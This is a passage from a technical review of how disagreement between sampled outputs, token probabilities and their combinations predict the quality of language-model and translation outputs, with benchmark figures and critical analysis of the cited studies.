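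Lin and colleagues found that the choice of similarity measure mattered more than how the similarities were combined. Entailment worked better as a measure of similarity than the absence of contradiction. When they asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, one model's ten answers included "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". These answers do not contradict one another, so the contradiction score showed low uncertainty, while the entailment score showed high uncertainty.

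Chattopadhyay, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Concentration Uncertainty*, argue that entailment suits short answers but breaks down on longer and more complex texts. They use a separate model to turn each output into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning as a direction in space, and measure how tightly the directions cluster. Their score is 1/κ, where κ is the concentration of a von Mises–Fisher distribution (roughly a bell curve for directions) fitted to the embeddings. They report that it performs as well as or better than semantic entropy. Average pairwise cosine similarity would rank inputs identically without fitting a distribution, because κ depends only on the length of the average embedding, and for a fixed number of outputs that length depends only on this similarity. The score is therefore related to D-Lex-Sim, with embeddings in place of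 METEOR.

### Scoring an input and scoring an output

Averaging over all pairs of outputs gives one number per input, so it can't be used to separate good outputs from bad ones in the same set. Suppose eight of ten answers are "Paris" and two are "Lyon", and the distance between two answers is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Then 16 of the 45 pairs differ, so the average distance is 0.36 whichever answer the system delivers. If we instead compare one given answer with the other nine, the average distance is 0.22 for "Paris" and 0.89 for "Lyon". The mean of these values over all ten answers is again 0.36.

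Lin and colleagues call the all-pairs value "uncertainty" and the value for one output "confidence". They found that confidence generally predicted better whether a particular answer was correct. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of value for ten random samples per question from the model Gemma 3 4B, with similarity measured by entailment probability. The all-pairs average had a mean PRR of 0.469 over six collections of questions. *Dissimilarity*, the paper's term for the distance from the delivered answer to the samples, had a mean PRR of 0.630. (The table with these figures is headed PR-AUC, but its averages equal the paper's PRR figures for the same model.) On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, dissimilarity doubled the PRR, from 0.311 to 0.626.

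SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, also scores a given output, but sentence by sentence. It compares each sentence of an answer with 20 sampled outputs, and a sentence that finds little support among them gets a high score. There are several ways to make the comparison:

- The word-count version looks for the word in the sentence that occurs least often across the outputs. An invented name or date is likely to be rare.
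- The BERTScore version finds the most similar sentence in each sampled output, using embeddings of the words, and averages the similarities.
- The entailment version averages the probability that the sentence contradicts each sampled output, setting aside the "neither" category.
- The prompt version asks a language model whether each sampled output supports the sentence, and counts "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1.

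Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 passages about people and other subjects from Wikipedia, and annotators labeled each of the 1,908 sentences as accurate, partly wrong or entirely wrong. Over whole passages, Spearman's correlation with the labels was 0.56 for BERTScore, 0.65 for word counts, 0.74 for entailment and 0.78 for prompts, compared with 0.54 for the average log-probability of GPT-3's own tokens. The study did not include average ROUGE-L over pairs, so word counts are its nearest equivalent to lexical similarity. Entailment and prompts did clearly better than word counts, but BERTScore, which is also meant to compare meaning, did worse.

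### When sets of words are enough

Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBA UQ*, view word overlap more favourably. In their experience, the most suitable measures treat each output as a set of words or tokens. They mainly use the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that occur in either. It ignores word order, and inserting "not" into a long sentence barely changes it.

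They tested the approach on nine datasets, three each for question answering, summarisation, and translating questions into SQL database queries. For each input, they drew five outputs at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. They compared similarity measures most closely on BIRD, a dataset of SQL tasks. The next table gives the AUROC of two scores for each measure. The first score is an output's average similarity to the other outputs. The second comes from a random forest classifier that they trained on the similarities and on labels of which outputs were correct.

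| Similarity measure | Average | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| ROUGE-1 (single words) | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Cosine of embeddings | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Comparison of SQL clauses | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Same type of SQL query | 0.58 | 0.57 |

In Bhattacharjya and colleagues' SQL experiments with plain averages, Jaccard beats both embeddings and the measures designed for SQL. Training removes almost all the difference between Jaccard, ROUGE and embeddings. The researchers check whether each query is correct by running it on the database, so Jaccard gains no advantage from a quality score that also counts words. They left out entailment measures as unsuitable for SQL, so the study does not show that Jaccard beats entailment on ordinary prose.

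The trained classifier helped much more in some tests than in others. When Granite 3.1 8B summarized chat conversations, AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.86. With Codellama on Spider, another SQL collection, it rose only from 0.68 to 0.69. Training also improved calibration, so answers with a confidence of 0.8 were closer to being right 80% of the time. But the classifier needs labeled examples, and half of each collection was used to train it. Many users measure disagreement to avoid needing labels.

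### What randomness to use

Dropout and ensembles vary the network, while temperature sampling varies only the choice of tokens. With dropout, the amount of variation depends on the share of units disabled, which Fomicheva and colleagues set to 30%, as in training. With an ensemble, the variation comes from separate training runs, which Kuhn and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive for large language models, although they expect that an ensemble would improve the scores. With temperature sampling, the user only has to change one number, the temperature.

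At temperature 0 every output is the same, so all measures of disagreement fail. Low temperatures have a milder form of the problem. Take a model that gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, each a single token:

| Temperature | Probability of the first answer | Chance that a random pair differs | Chance that ten outputs all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
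| 2 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.02 |

The model is the same in every row, but at a temperature of 0.5, more than half of the sets of ten outputs show no disagreement. A threshold chosen at one temperature therefore does not apply at another.

High temperatures create variety that has little to do with what the model has learned. Kuhn and colleagues found that at a temperature of 1.5, many answers to CoQA questions were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. The classifier could not reliably group such answers, judging equivalence correctly in 61% of cases, compared with over 92% at lower temperatures. Semantic entropy worked best at a temperature of 0.5 on both TriviaQA and CoQA.

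The best temperature depends on the model and the measure. Fadeeva and colleagues tried six settings from 0.7 to 1.7 on 500-question subsets of TriviaQA and CoQA. Their dissimilarity score did best at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.2, depending on the model and the questions. They reweighted the outputs to compensate for the changed temperature, so their figures do not transfer directly to unweighted scores. Bhattacharjya and colleagues sample at six temperatures instead of one, but score only the outputs from the lowest three because outputs at higher temperatures were worse.

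### How many outputs

The random error of an all-pairs average falls roughly with the square root of the number of outputs, so halving it takes about four times as many outputs. The number of pairs grows much faster, from 45 with ten outputs to 190 with twenty, but precision does not keep pace because the pairs share outputs. One unusual output among ten affects nine of the 45 pairs.

In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the true disagreement at temperature 1 is 0.32. The table compares the typical error (the standard deviation) of the estimate with the error from the same number of unrelated pairs.

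| Outputs | Pairs | Typical error | Error if the pairs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 435 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

With ten sampled outputs, a true disagreement of 0.32 can easily be measured as 0.16 or 0.48. This is poor precision for a fixed threshold, but ranking inputs can work with more noise as long as they differ widely in their true disagreement.

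Across experiments, most of the benefit comes from the first few outputs sampled. Lin and colleagues found that three outputs already gave a large improvement over removing answers at random. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 outputs on CoQA, saw no significant gain beyond ten, and used ten from then on. Fomicheva and colleagues used 30 dropout runs, following earlier work, but reported very small improvements beyond ten. For SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues found steady but diminishing gains up to 20. Its prompt version reached a Spearman correlation of 0.76 with four sampled outputs and 0.78 with twenty. The word-count version needed the most outputs to level off, probably because it has to estimate how common individual words are.

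### Replacing random samples with beam search

Short answers often repeat. Fadeeva and colleagues sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B for each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. When the model's most probable answer was two to four tokens long, about 30–50% of the outputs duplicated an earlier one. At eight tokens or more, the share was about 17%. Duplicates are informative, since an answer that appears six times in ten probably has a probability near 0.6. But when the program can read that probability directly from the model, estimating it from repeated samples is imprecise and wastes computation.

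They therefore replace the random samples with the results of one beam search. A search of width M returns M different texts b₁ to b_M, together with their probabilities. Each text receives a weight in proportion to its probability,

wᵢ = p(bᵢ | x) / Σⱼ p(bⱼ | x)

and the dissimilarity of the delivered answer y* is the weighted average of its distances to them:

U = Σᵢ wᵢ (1 − s(bᵢ, y*))

Similarity here is measured by entailment probability. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 to three different answers and spreads the remaining 0.1 over others, and the system delivers the first. The true dissimilarity between that answer and the model's outputs is 0.4. A beam of three texts estimates it as 0.3/0.9, or 0.33, every time. Three random samples give the right value on average, but their typical error is 0.28.

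The beam result has no random error, but it is biased because it omits every text outside the beam. If the beam texts have a total probability of m, and the average distance to y* differs by δ between the texts inside and outside the beam, the error is (1 − m)δ. For M random samples, the typical error is σ/√M, where σ is the standard deviation of the distances. Beam search is more accurate when

(1 − m)δ < σ/√M

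Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that beam search must be more accurate whenever m exceeds 1 − 1/(2√M), which is 0.84 for ten texts. This does not follow, because they use the largest possible value of σ where a guarantee requires the smallest. For example, if m is 0.85 and all the beam texts agree with y* while all others disagree, the error is 0.15 for beam search and 0.11 for sampling. Since σ² is at least m(1 − m)δ², beam search is guaranteed to be more accurate when m exceeds M/(M + 1), which is 0.91 for ten texts. Only 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions passed even the lower threshold, so the case for beam search depends mainly on the experiments.

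The experiments covered six sets of questions and three models. Each model was tested in a base version and an "instruct" version, which its developers had trained further to follow instructions. The table shows the average PRR with ten outputs.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B base | Llama 3.1 8B instruct | Gemma 3 4B base | Gemma 3 4B instruct | Qwen 3 8B base | Qwen 3 8B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
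| Lexical similarity, random samples | 0.411 | 0.366 | 0.426 | 0.247 | 0.425 | 0.237 |
| Semantic entropy, random samples | 0.414 | 0.376 | 0.401 | 0.293 | 0.319 | 0.299 |
| Dissimilarity, random samples | 0.505 | 0.379 | 0.630 | 0.206 | 0.477 | 0.327 |
| Dissimilarity, beam search | 0.543 | 0.417 | 0.650 | 0.252 | 0.478 | 0.355 |

Beam search raised the PRR of dissimilarity for all six models, by between 0.001 and 0.046. Many of these gains are no larger than the margins of error, which range from about 0.02 to 0.07, but Fadeeva and colleagues found that beam search also improved four other scores that compare the delivered answer with the other generated texts. The advantage was greatest for short answers and became negligible at about seven tokens. On TriviaQA with the base version of Gemma, beam search came close to its best result with only three to five texts.

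All-pairs scores did not benefit from beam search. With Gemma's base version, the mean PRR of the all-pairs entailment average was 0.469 with random samples and 0.467 with beam search, and on CoQA it fell from 0.385 to 0.328. The PRR of semantic entropy rose from 0.401 to 0.472, but part of the gain may come from a difference in formula, because the random-sample version weights clusters equally and the beam-search version weights them by probability. Weighting does not always help. For Llama on TriviaQA, dissimilarity had a PRR of 0.623 with weighted beam-search texts and 0.668 when every text counted equally.

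These results seem to conflict with those of Kuhn and colleagues, who found that beam search lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.758 to 0.735. But they ran a separate randomised beam search for each answer. Each run favoured the most probable texts and nothing forced the runs to differ, so the answers became less diverse. Fadeeva and colleagues take all their texts from a single search, which guarantees that the texts are distinct. They limited answers to 20 tokens, and it remains unclear whether the method helps with longer texts.

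### The cost

Generating the outputs usually takes more compute than any other step. The next table shows the number of outputs generated per input in each work's main experiments, including the one the system would deliver.

| Source | Origin of the variation | Generations per input |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | dropout | 10 |
| Fomicheva and colleagues | dropout | 31 |
| Kuhn and colleagues | temperature | 11 |
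| Manakul and colleagues | temperature | 21 |
| Lin and colleagues | temperature | 20 |
| Bhattacharjya and colleagues | six temperatures | 30 |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | temperature | 10 |

D-TP and D-Var take less compute than D-Lex-Sim because their dropout runs only rescore a finished translation. Beam search adds almost no compute if the system already uses it to produce its answer. Otherwise, a search of width ten has to extend ten partial texts at every step.

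Comparing the outputs takes much less computation than generating them if the measure counts words or uses a small classifier. Ten outputs form 45 pairs, and an entailment classifier must check each pair in both directions, but Kuhn and colleagues note that one such comparison takes less time than generating a single token with the main model. They also compare each new answer with only one member of each existing cluster, which reduces the number of comparisons. The prompt version of SelfCheckGPT is the exception because it calls a language model to check each sentence against each output. The passages in its test average eight sentences, so checking one against 20 outputs takes about 160 calls. Manakul and colleagues suggest the entailment version as more practical.

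A score from a single run can sometimes work better than disagreement between samples, and it requires no extra generation. In the experiments of Fadeeva and colleagues with the instruct version of Gemma 3 4B, the average entropy of the model's token probabilities had a PRR of 0.317, compared with 0.206 for dissimilarity with ten random samples and 0.252 for dissimilarity with beam search.

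## Does disagreement predict the quality of an output?

In most tests, outputs with low disagreement are better on average than outputs with high disagreement. The strength of this relation varies widely, with correlations for the same measure ranging from 0.17 to 0.67. The probability that the model assigns to the output it delivers also predicts quality, and reading it takes almost no computation when the model is accessible. In that case, disagreement is worth its extra computation only if it predicts quality better than the probability does, or if combining the two improves the prediction.

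### Familiar and unfamiliar text

Xiao and colleagues trained a translation model on 4.6 million pairs of German and English sentences and tested it on 3,000 German sentences from the news. They generated ten translations of each sentence with dropout, calculated the BLEU variance, and kept only the sentences where it was lowest. They then used BLEU to score the remaining translations against human references. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen sentences and with the shortest sentences.

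| Share of sentences kept | Lowest BLEU variance | Random | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42.87 | 32.06 | 29.62 |
| 30% | 41.28 | 31.93 | 31.48 |
| 40% | 39.39 | 32.26 | 32.38 |

Keeping the most certain fifth of outputs raised BLEU by 10.8 points over random selection, and keeping the most certain two fifths raised it by 7.1. Keeping short sentences did not bring a similar gain, so BLEU variance does more than pick out short texts. But BLEU variance was lowest for outputs of 21 to 50 words, and the researchers did not test a filter that keeps medium-length sentences.

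They also compared BLEU variance with the *beam score*, which comes from one ordinary run without dropout. It is the log-probability of the translation, partly corrected for its length |y| in tokens:

BS = log p(y | x) / ((5 + |y|) / 6)^0.6

In an English-to-German test with the same 4.6 million training pairs, the beam score did slightly better than BLEU variance. Using five times as many dropout outputs did not close the gap. But when the researchers cut the training set to 100,000 or 50,000 pairs, BLEU variance did much better than the beam score. They suggest that for a model with so little training data, even ordinary news sentences are partly unfamiliar.

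Other experiments deliberately used unfamiliar input. The team trained a model on 284,000 sentence pairs of news commentary and had it translate speeches from the European Parliament. BLEU variance predicted quality much better than the beam score, whose retention curve was erratic. BLEU variance was also the better predictor on news sentences with this model, which again suggests that the size of the training set matters.

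In the most extreme test, Xiao and colleagues mixed 3,000 of the Dutch sentences described earlier with the 3,000 German ones and gave them all to the large German–English model. Even the shortest Dutch outputs had an average BLEU variance of 4,772, while the highest average for any length of German output was 2,794. A filter on BLEU variance therefore removed most of the Dutch before it removed much of the German, and the more certain half of the mixture scored almost as well as German alone. The effect was large, but the task was easy because a program that identifies languages could also have removed the Dutch. The researchers themselves distinguish between recognising unfamiliar input, which was their aim, and estimating the quality of translations of familiar input.

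Their curves are also based on different translations, because the system delivers the consensus output when it uses BLEU variance and the model's ordinary translation when it uses the beam score. A higher curve can therefore mean that the measure ranks sentences better, that the delivered translations are better, or both.

### Tests against human ratings

Fomicheva and colleagues compared disagreement with human judgement on familiar kinds of input. They used neural models to translate Wikipedia sentences in six language pairs, with 1,000 test sentences per pair, and measured disagreement across 30 dropout runs per sentence. Professional translators rated the translations from 0 to 100. Each test sentence received six ratings, which the researchers standardised because some raters are stricter than others.

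The table gives the absolute value of Pearson's correlation with the ratings. D-Lex-Sim compares the texts from different dropout runs. D-TP and D-Var are the mean and the variance of the log-probabilities that those runs assign to one finished translation. The trained estimator is a separate model trained on 7,000 rated translations for each language pair.

| Language pair | Middle half of ratings | D-Lex-Sim | D-Var | D-TP | Probability without dropout | Trained estimator |
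|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 80.7–92.7 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| English–Chinese | 58.7–79.0 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Romanian–English | 50.1–92.3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Estonian–English | 40.5–89.3 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Sinhala–English | 26.0–77.7 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Nepali–English | 23.3–49.0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

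D-Lex-Sim did better than the ordinary probability in five of the six language pairs. Its average correlation was 0.48, close to the trained estimator's 0.51, although D-Lex-Sim uses no ratings. D-Var averaged only 0.28 and came close to D-Lex-Sim only for English–German, where all the measures did poorly.

The results for D-TP complicate the case for comparing texts. D-TP uses no second translation, but it averaged 0.49, slightly more than D-Lex-Sim, and did better in four language pairs. For these models, much of the improvement over ordinary probability therefore seems to come from dropout itself. D-Lex-Sim did better only for Sinhala and Nepali, the languages with the least training data.

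Good and bad translations can have nearly the same average log-probability per token. Two translations from Estonian averaged −0.50 and −0.48, but raters gave the first 62 points and the second 1. In the second, common function words had very high probabilities and content words had low ones, so its average was close to that of the first.

Ordinary probabilities also barely changed on unfamiliar text. The researchers selected the 500 Estonian Wikipedia sentences furthest from the training data. The average log-probability was −0.445 for these sentences and −0.440 for familiar ones. With dropout, the averages were −0.685 and −0.592, a larger and statistically significant gap. This agrees with the finding of Xiao and colleagues that dropout helps most when the input is unlike the training data.

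Training also affects how well a model's probabilities predict translation quality. Fomicheva and colleagues trained the Estonian model for 60 passes through the data and tested it after each one. Translation quality levelled off, while the correlation between probability and quality kept falling. Once a model gets most training examples right, further training can still reduce its measured error by making the probabilities more extreme. Two models that translate equally well can therefore differ in how reliable their probabilities are.

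### Why a narrow range of quality lowers the correlation

Of the six models, the English–German model produced the best translations, and all the measures tracked their quality badly. Fomicheva and colleagues attribute this mainly to the small differences in quality between its translations, half of which received ratings between 80.7 and 92.7.

To understand the effect, suppose that a score equals the true quality plus a random error. If the quality of the outputs has standard deviation σ_q and the error has standard deviation σ_e, the correlation between score and quality is

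r = σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

With an error of 20 points and a quality spread of 30, r is 0.83. If the spread falls to 10, r falls to 0.45. The score is as accurate for each sentence as before, but the differences in quality between sentences are now smaller than its errors.

The published figures allow a rough check. We can estimate σ_q for each language pair from the middle half of its ratings, assuming they are normally distributed, and choose σ_e so that the formula gives the observed 0.67 for Romanian. The formula then predicts 0.25 for English–German and 0.40 for English–Chinese, where D-Lex-Sim reached 0.17 and 0.31. The narrow range could therefore account for most of the drop in both pairs, but it doesn't explain the other results. The formula predicts 0.74 for Sinhala and 0.48 for Nepali, where the observed values are 0.51 and 0.60.

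Errors in the ratings reduce the correlation further. Two people who rated the same English–German translation differed by 13.7 points on average, more than the interquartile range of all the ratings. Averaging six ratings reduces this noise but does not remove it.

PRR has the same weakness, even though it divides the gain from a score by the best possible gain. If disagreement and quality are jointly normal, keeping a given share of the outputs with the lowest disagreement raises average quality by r·σ_q·h, where r is the size of the correlation, σ_q is the standard deviation of quality, and h depends only on the share. A perfect ordering raises it by σ_q·h. The ratio is r for every share, so PRR equals r and falls with the correlation when the range narrows.

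A low correlation on a very good system is therefore weak evidence against the measure, and a high correlation on a mix of excellent and terrible outputs is weak evidence for it. A poor ranking also does less harm when nearly all translations are good, because a filter has little to remove.

### Summaries

Gidiotis and Tsoumakas applied the idea to two summarisation models, BART and PEGASUS, on three collections. XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, CNN/DM pairs news articles with bullet points, and AESLC pairs emails from the company Enron with their subject lines. The researchers had no BART model for AESLC. They used dropout to generate 10 or 20 summaries of each text, removed the texts with the highest BLEUVarN, and scored the consensus outputs for the rest with ROUGE.

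The next table gives the increase in ROUGE-1 with 20 summaries per text. The last column converts the final percentage into a score.

| Collection and model | ROUGE-1, all texts | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed | ROUGE-1, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, BART | 43.1 | +6.5% | +13.2% | +22.5% | 52.8 |
| XSum, PEGASUS | 45.3 | +8.0% | +15.8% | +26.3% | 57.2 |
| CNN/DM, BART | 42.8 | +3.2% | +5.3% | +8.3% | 46.3 |
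| CNN/DM, PEGASUS | 42.3 | +4.6% | +8.5% | +14.7% | 48.5 |
| AESLC, PEGASUS | 36.4 | +18.7% | +36.0% | +58.4% | 57.7 |

The largest gain was 58%, or about 21 points, though the paper's text gives it as 58 points. In every collection, ROUGE rose steadily over the first 80% of removals and then much faster, so the summaries with the lowest disagreement scored much higher than the rest. BLEUVarN was close to zero for the texts with the highest ROUGE scores.

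Gidiotis and Tsoumakas suggest that the gains were smallest on CNN/DM because its summaries mostly reuse sentences from the article, while summaries in the other collections reword it. The gains may also depend on how much the quality of outputs varies. Email subject lines are so short that one generated line can easily match every word of the reference and the next match none, so filtering out the bad ones can raise the average score more. The paper does not report the gain from a perfect filter, so its percentages cannot show whether BLEUVarN ranks emails better than news articles or whether the emails had more bad outputs to remove.

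Doubling the number of summaries from 10 to 20 raised the gain after removing 75% from 54.4% to 58.4% for PEGASUS on emails, but lowered it slightly for BART on CNN/DM, from 8.8% to 8.3%. The study shows that summaries with low disagreement score better, but it didn't compare disagreement with any other measure, so it doesn't show that they score better than summaries with high probability.

### Large language models

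Vashurin and colleagues made that comparison for language models in their LM-Polygraph benchmark. They tested two base models, Stable LM 2 12B and Mistral 7B v0.2, on four question datasets, two translation datasets and one summarization dataset. They used at most 2,000 inputs from most of the datasets and measured PRR as up to half the outputs were removed.

Besides TriviaQA and CoQA, the question sets included GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects. The quality scores differed by task and included AlignScore, a model that estimates whether one text supports the claims in another, and COMET, a model that learned to score translations from human ratings. In the table, "probability" means the probability of the whole delivered output, and "entailment" means U_Deg, Lin and colleagues' average over all pairs.

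| Task and quality score | Lexical similarity, Stable LM | Probability, Stable LM | Entailment, Stable LM | Lexical similarity, Mistral | Probability, Mistral | Entailment, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, AlignScore | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| CoQA, AlignScore | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| GSM8k, accuracy | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
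| MMLU, accuracy | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| German–English, COMET | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| French–English, COMET | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| XSum, ROUGE-L | 0.20 | −0.24 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Lexical similarity, here the average ROUGE-L over pairs of sampled outputs, had a positive PRR in every row. It achieved about 60% of the possible gain on TriviaQA, between a quarter and a half on most other tasks, and 20% or less on XSum. Using BLEU instead of ROUGE-L made most results worse. For example, PRR fell from 0.47 to 0.36 for German–English translation with Stable LM.

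The advantage over plain probability is small. Lexical similarity did better in eight of the fourteen comparisons, worse in five and the same in one, and most of the differences were no more than a few hundredths. The exceptions are MMLU, where probability was clearly better, and XSum with Stable LM, where filtering by probability removed better summaries than it kept. Entailment was the best of these three measures on TriviaQA and CoQA but the worst on the mathematics problems.

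The researchers also grouped the outputs of all tasks by length and measured the quality of each group with AlignScore. The results suggest a much sharper contrast.

| Output length in characters | Probability | Lexical similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.57 |

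Vashurin and colleagues use this evidence to recommend probability-based measures for short answers and sampling for long ones. But the groups mix tasks, which probably exaggerates the advantage of sampling. Translations and XSum summaries are both often a single sentence, so many of them fall into the same groups. Their average AlignScores are more than 0.8 for the translations and less than 0.1 for the summaries. A measure can therefore have a high PRR in a mixed group by separating translations from summaries, without ranking the outputs of either task well. Lexical similarity had a PRR by AlignScore of only 0.11 and 0.14 within the German–English translations, and 0.07 and 0.28 within the summaries. Values as high as 0.72 for the mixed groups are hard to explain unless they come mostly from differences between tasks.

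When a service hides token probabilities, the obvious alternative to sampling is to ask the model how confident it is. In the benchmark's tests of GPT-4o-mini, lexical similarity between samples had a PRR of 0.58 on TriviaQA and 0.36 on CoQA, while the best method of asking reached 0.55 and 0.28. On MMLU, asking did better, with 0.44 against 0.29. The chat version of Stable LM showed the same pattern with lower scores. For the instruction-following version of Mistral, asking did better on both TriviaQA and MMLU.

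### Is the probability of one output enough?

Vashurin and colleagues criticize many studies of uncertainty for omitting the probability of the delivered output as a baseline, although it is often hard to beat on short answers. This is to be expected when the answer is a single letter. Suppose that the model gives the delivered letter a probability p, and that two answers count as similar only if they are identical. The expected dissimilarity between the delivered answer and a sampled one is then 1 − p. If p is 0.8, ten sampled outputs estimate this with a typical error of 0.13, whereas anyone with access to the model can read p directly. Here the sampled outputs add no information about the delivered answer beyond its probability, which fits the results on MMLU.

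Longer outputs weaken the argument, because the model's probability is for one exact wording. If each of 30 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of only 0.04. If a good translation contains three places where either of two words would do equally well, there are eight equally good versions, and a model that finds them equally likely can give each at most an eighth of the total probability. Dividing the log-probability by the length corrects for the number of tokens but not for the number of acceptable wordings. Sampled outputs that differ only in those three places would still overlap heavily, so the word choices would affect lexical similarity less.

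Disagreement between samples can predict quality less well than a signal from a single run even when answers are not single letters, as Fadeeva and colleagues found with the instruct version of Gemma 3 4B. The results so far suggest that neither signal is reliably better, so it may be worth combining them.

### Combining probability and disagreement

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply the two signals. For a delivered output y* and sampled outputs y₁ to y_M, their score is

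U = −log p(y* | x) × (1/M) Σᵢ (1 − s(y*, yᵢ))

The first factor is large when the delivered output is improbable. The second is the delivered output's average dissimilarity to the sampled outputs, as defined earlier. The similarity s comes from a model trained on human judgements of how close two sentences are in meaning. The researchers also tried alternatives to the first factor, including the negative log-probability per token.

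Because the score multiplies an answer's negative log probability by its dissimilarity to the other samples, an unusually worded answer can still get a low uncertainty score if the samples agree with it. Suppose a delivered answer has a probability of only 0.05, but nearly all the sampled outputs paraphrase it, so its dissimilarity is 0.05. Its score is 3.00 × 0.05, or 0.15. Another answer has a probability of 0.6, but the other outputs contradict it, so its dissimilarity is 0.4. Its score is 0.51 × 0.4, or 0.20, which makes it slightly more uncertain than the first despite its much higher probability. A drawback of multiplying is that the score is 0 whenever all the sampled outputs match the delivered one, whatever its probability.

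The experiments used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B, on the same seven collections as the LM-Polygraph benchmark. The next table gives the average PRR for each type of task when the system delivers the *greedy* output, which it builds by always taking the most probable next token. The quality score for summaries is an AlignScore that measures how well the article supports the summary.

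| Model and task | Probability | Dissimilarity | Product of the two | Entailment, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, questions | 0.409 | 0.437 | 0.451 | 0.406 |
| Llama, translation | 0.399 | 0.421 | 0.519 | 0.302 |
| Llama, summaries | 0.328 | 0.024 | 0.378 | 0.081 |
| Mistral, questions | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.509 | 0.423 |
| Mistral, translation | 0.383 | 0.393 | 0.497 | 0.305 |
| Mistral, summaries | 0.287 | 0.051 | 0.330 | 0.137 |
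| Falcon, questions | 0.475 | 0.494 | 0.511 | 0.483 |
| Falcon, translation | 0.356 | 0.417 | 0.505 | 0.353 |
| Falcon, summaries | 0.201 | 0.226 | 0.257 | 0.201 |

The product did best in all nine rows. Its advantage over probability alone was about 0.04 for questions, 0.11 to 0.15 for translations and 0.04 to 0.06 for summaries. The gains were less consistent on individual datasets. On CoQA with Llama, for example, the product had a PRR of 0.349, lower than the 0.375 for dissimilarity alone.

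The gain was largest for translation even though probability and dissimilarity were each less predictive there than on questions. This makes sense if the two signals make different mistakes on translations and similar ones on short answers. Suppose that each signal has a correlation of r with quality and that the signals have a correlation of ρ with each other. The correlation of their standardised sum with quality is then

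r √(2 / (1 + ρ))

If we treat PRR as a correlation and the product as such a sum, the gains imply a ρ of roughly 0.2 for translation and 0.75 for question answering. These estimates are crude, but the difference fits the argument that sampling adds little information beyond the probability when answers are short.

On XSum, dissimilarity barely predicted quality for Llama and Mistral, while probability predicted it moderately well. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, lexical similarity had predicted quality better than probability on the same dataset. The two evaluations used different models, similarity measures and quality scores, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Given these results, the improvement in ROUGE that Gidiotis and Tsoumakas found with BART and PEGASUS does not guarantee that disagreement will identify unfaithful summaries from a language model.

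The researchers also tried adding the two factors, which worked worse. They say that a sum underemphasises the interaction between confidence and consistency, but the main problem seems to be the factors' difference in scale. A 30-token translation with an average log-probability of −0.3 per token has a first factor of 9, while dissimilarity never exceeds 1, so dissimilarity barely affects the sum. With Mistral, the sum's average PRR on translation was 0.389, compared with 0.383 for probability alone. When the first factor was the log-probability per token, whose scale is closer to that of dissimilarity, adding gave 0.478 and multiplying gave 0.472.

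Other design choices had modest effects too. Replacing the trained similarity model with ROUGE-L lowered Mistral's PRR from 0.595 to 0.546 on German–English translation and from 0.671 to 0.649 on TriviaQA, but raised it from 0.503 to 0.536 on GSM8k. Averaging dissimilarity over all pairs of outputs, instead of only the pairs that include the delivered output, usually lowered the product's PRR by only one or two hundredths. The probability factor already describes the delivered output, so it matters less whether the dissimilarity factor does.

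The *CoCoA* experiments also test a second set-up, in which the system delivers the most probable of several random samples. Some of the figures are much higher. For Falcon on GSM8k, a version of the product that uses log-probability per token had a PRR of 1.000, compared with 0.478 for greedy outputs. But Falcon's accuracy fell from 78% to 21%. Short texts tend to have a higher total probability, so the system probably often delivered answers without a proper solution, which are easy to recognise. Adding many obvious failures makes a measure look excellent, which is the reverse of the English–German case. The results for greedy outputs are a better guide to how the measure would perform in use.

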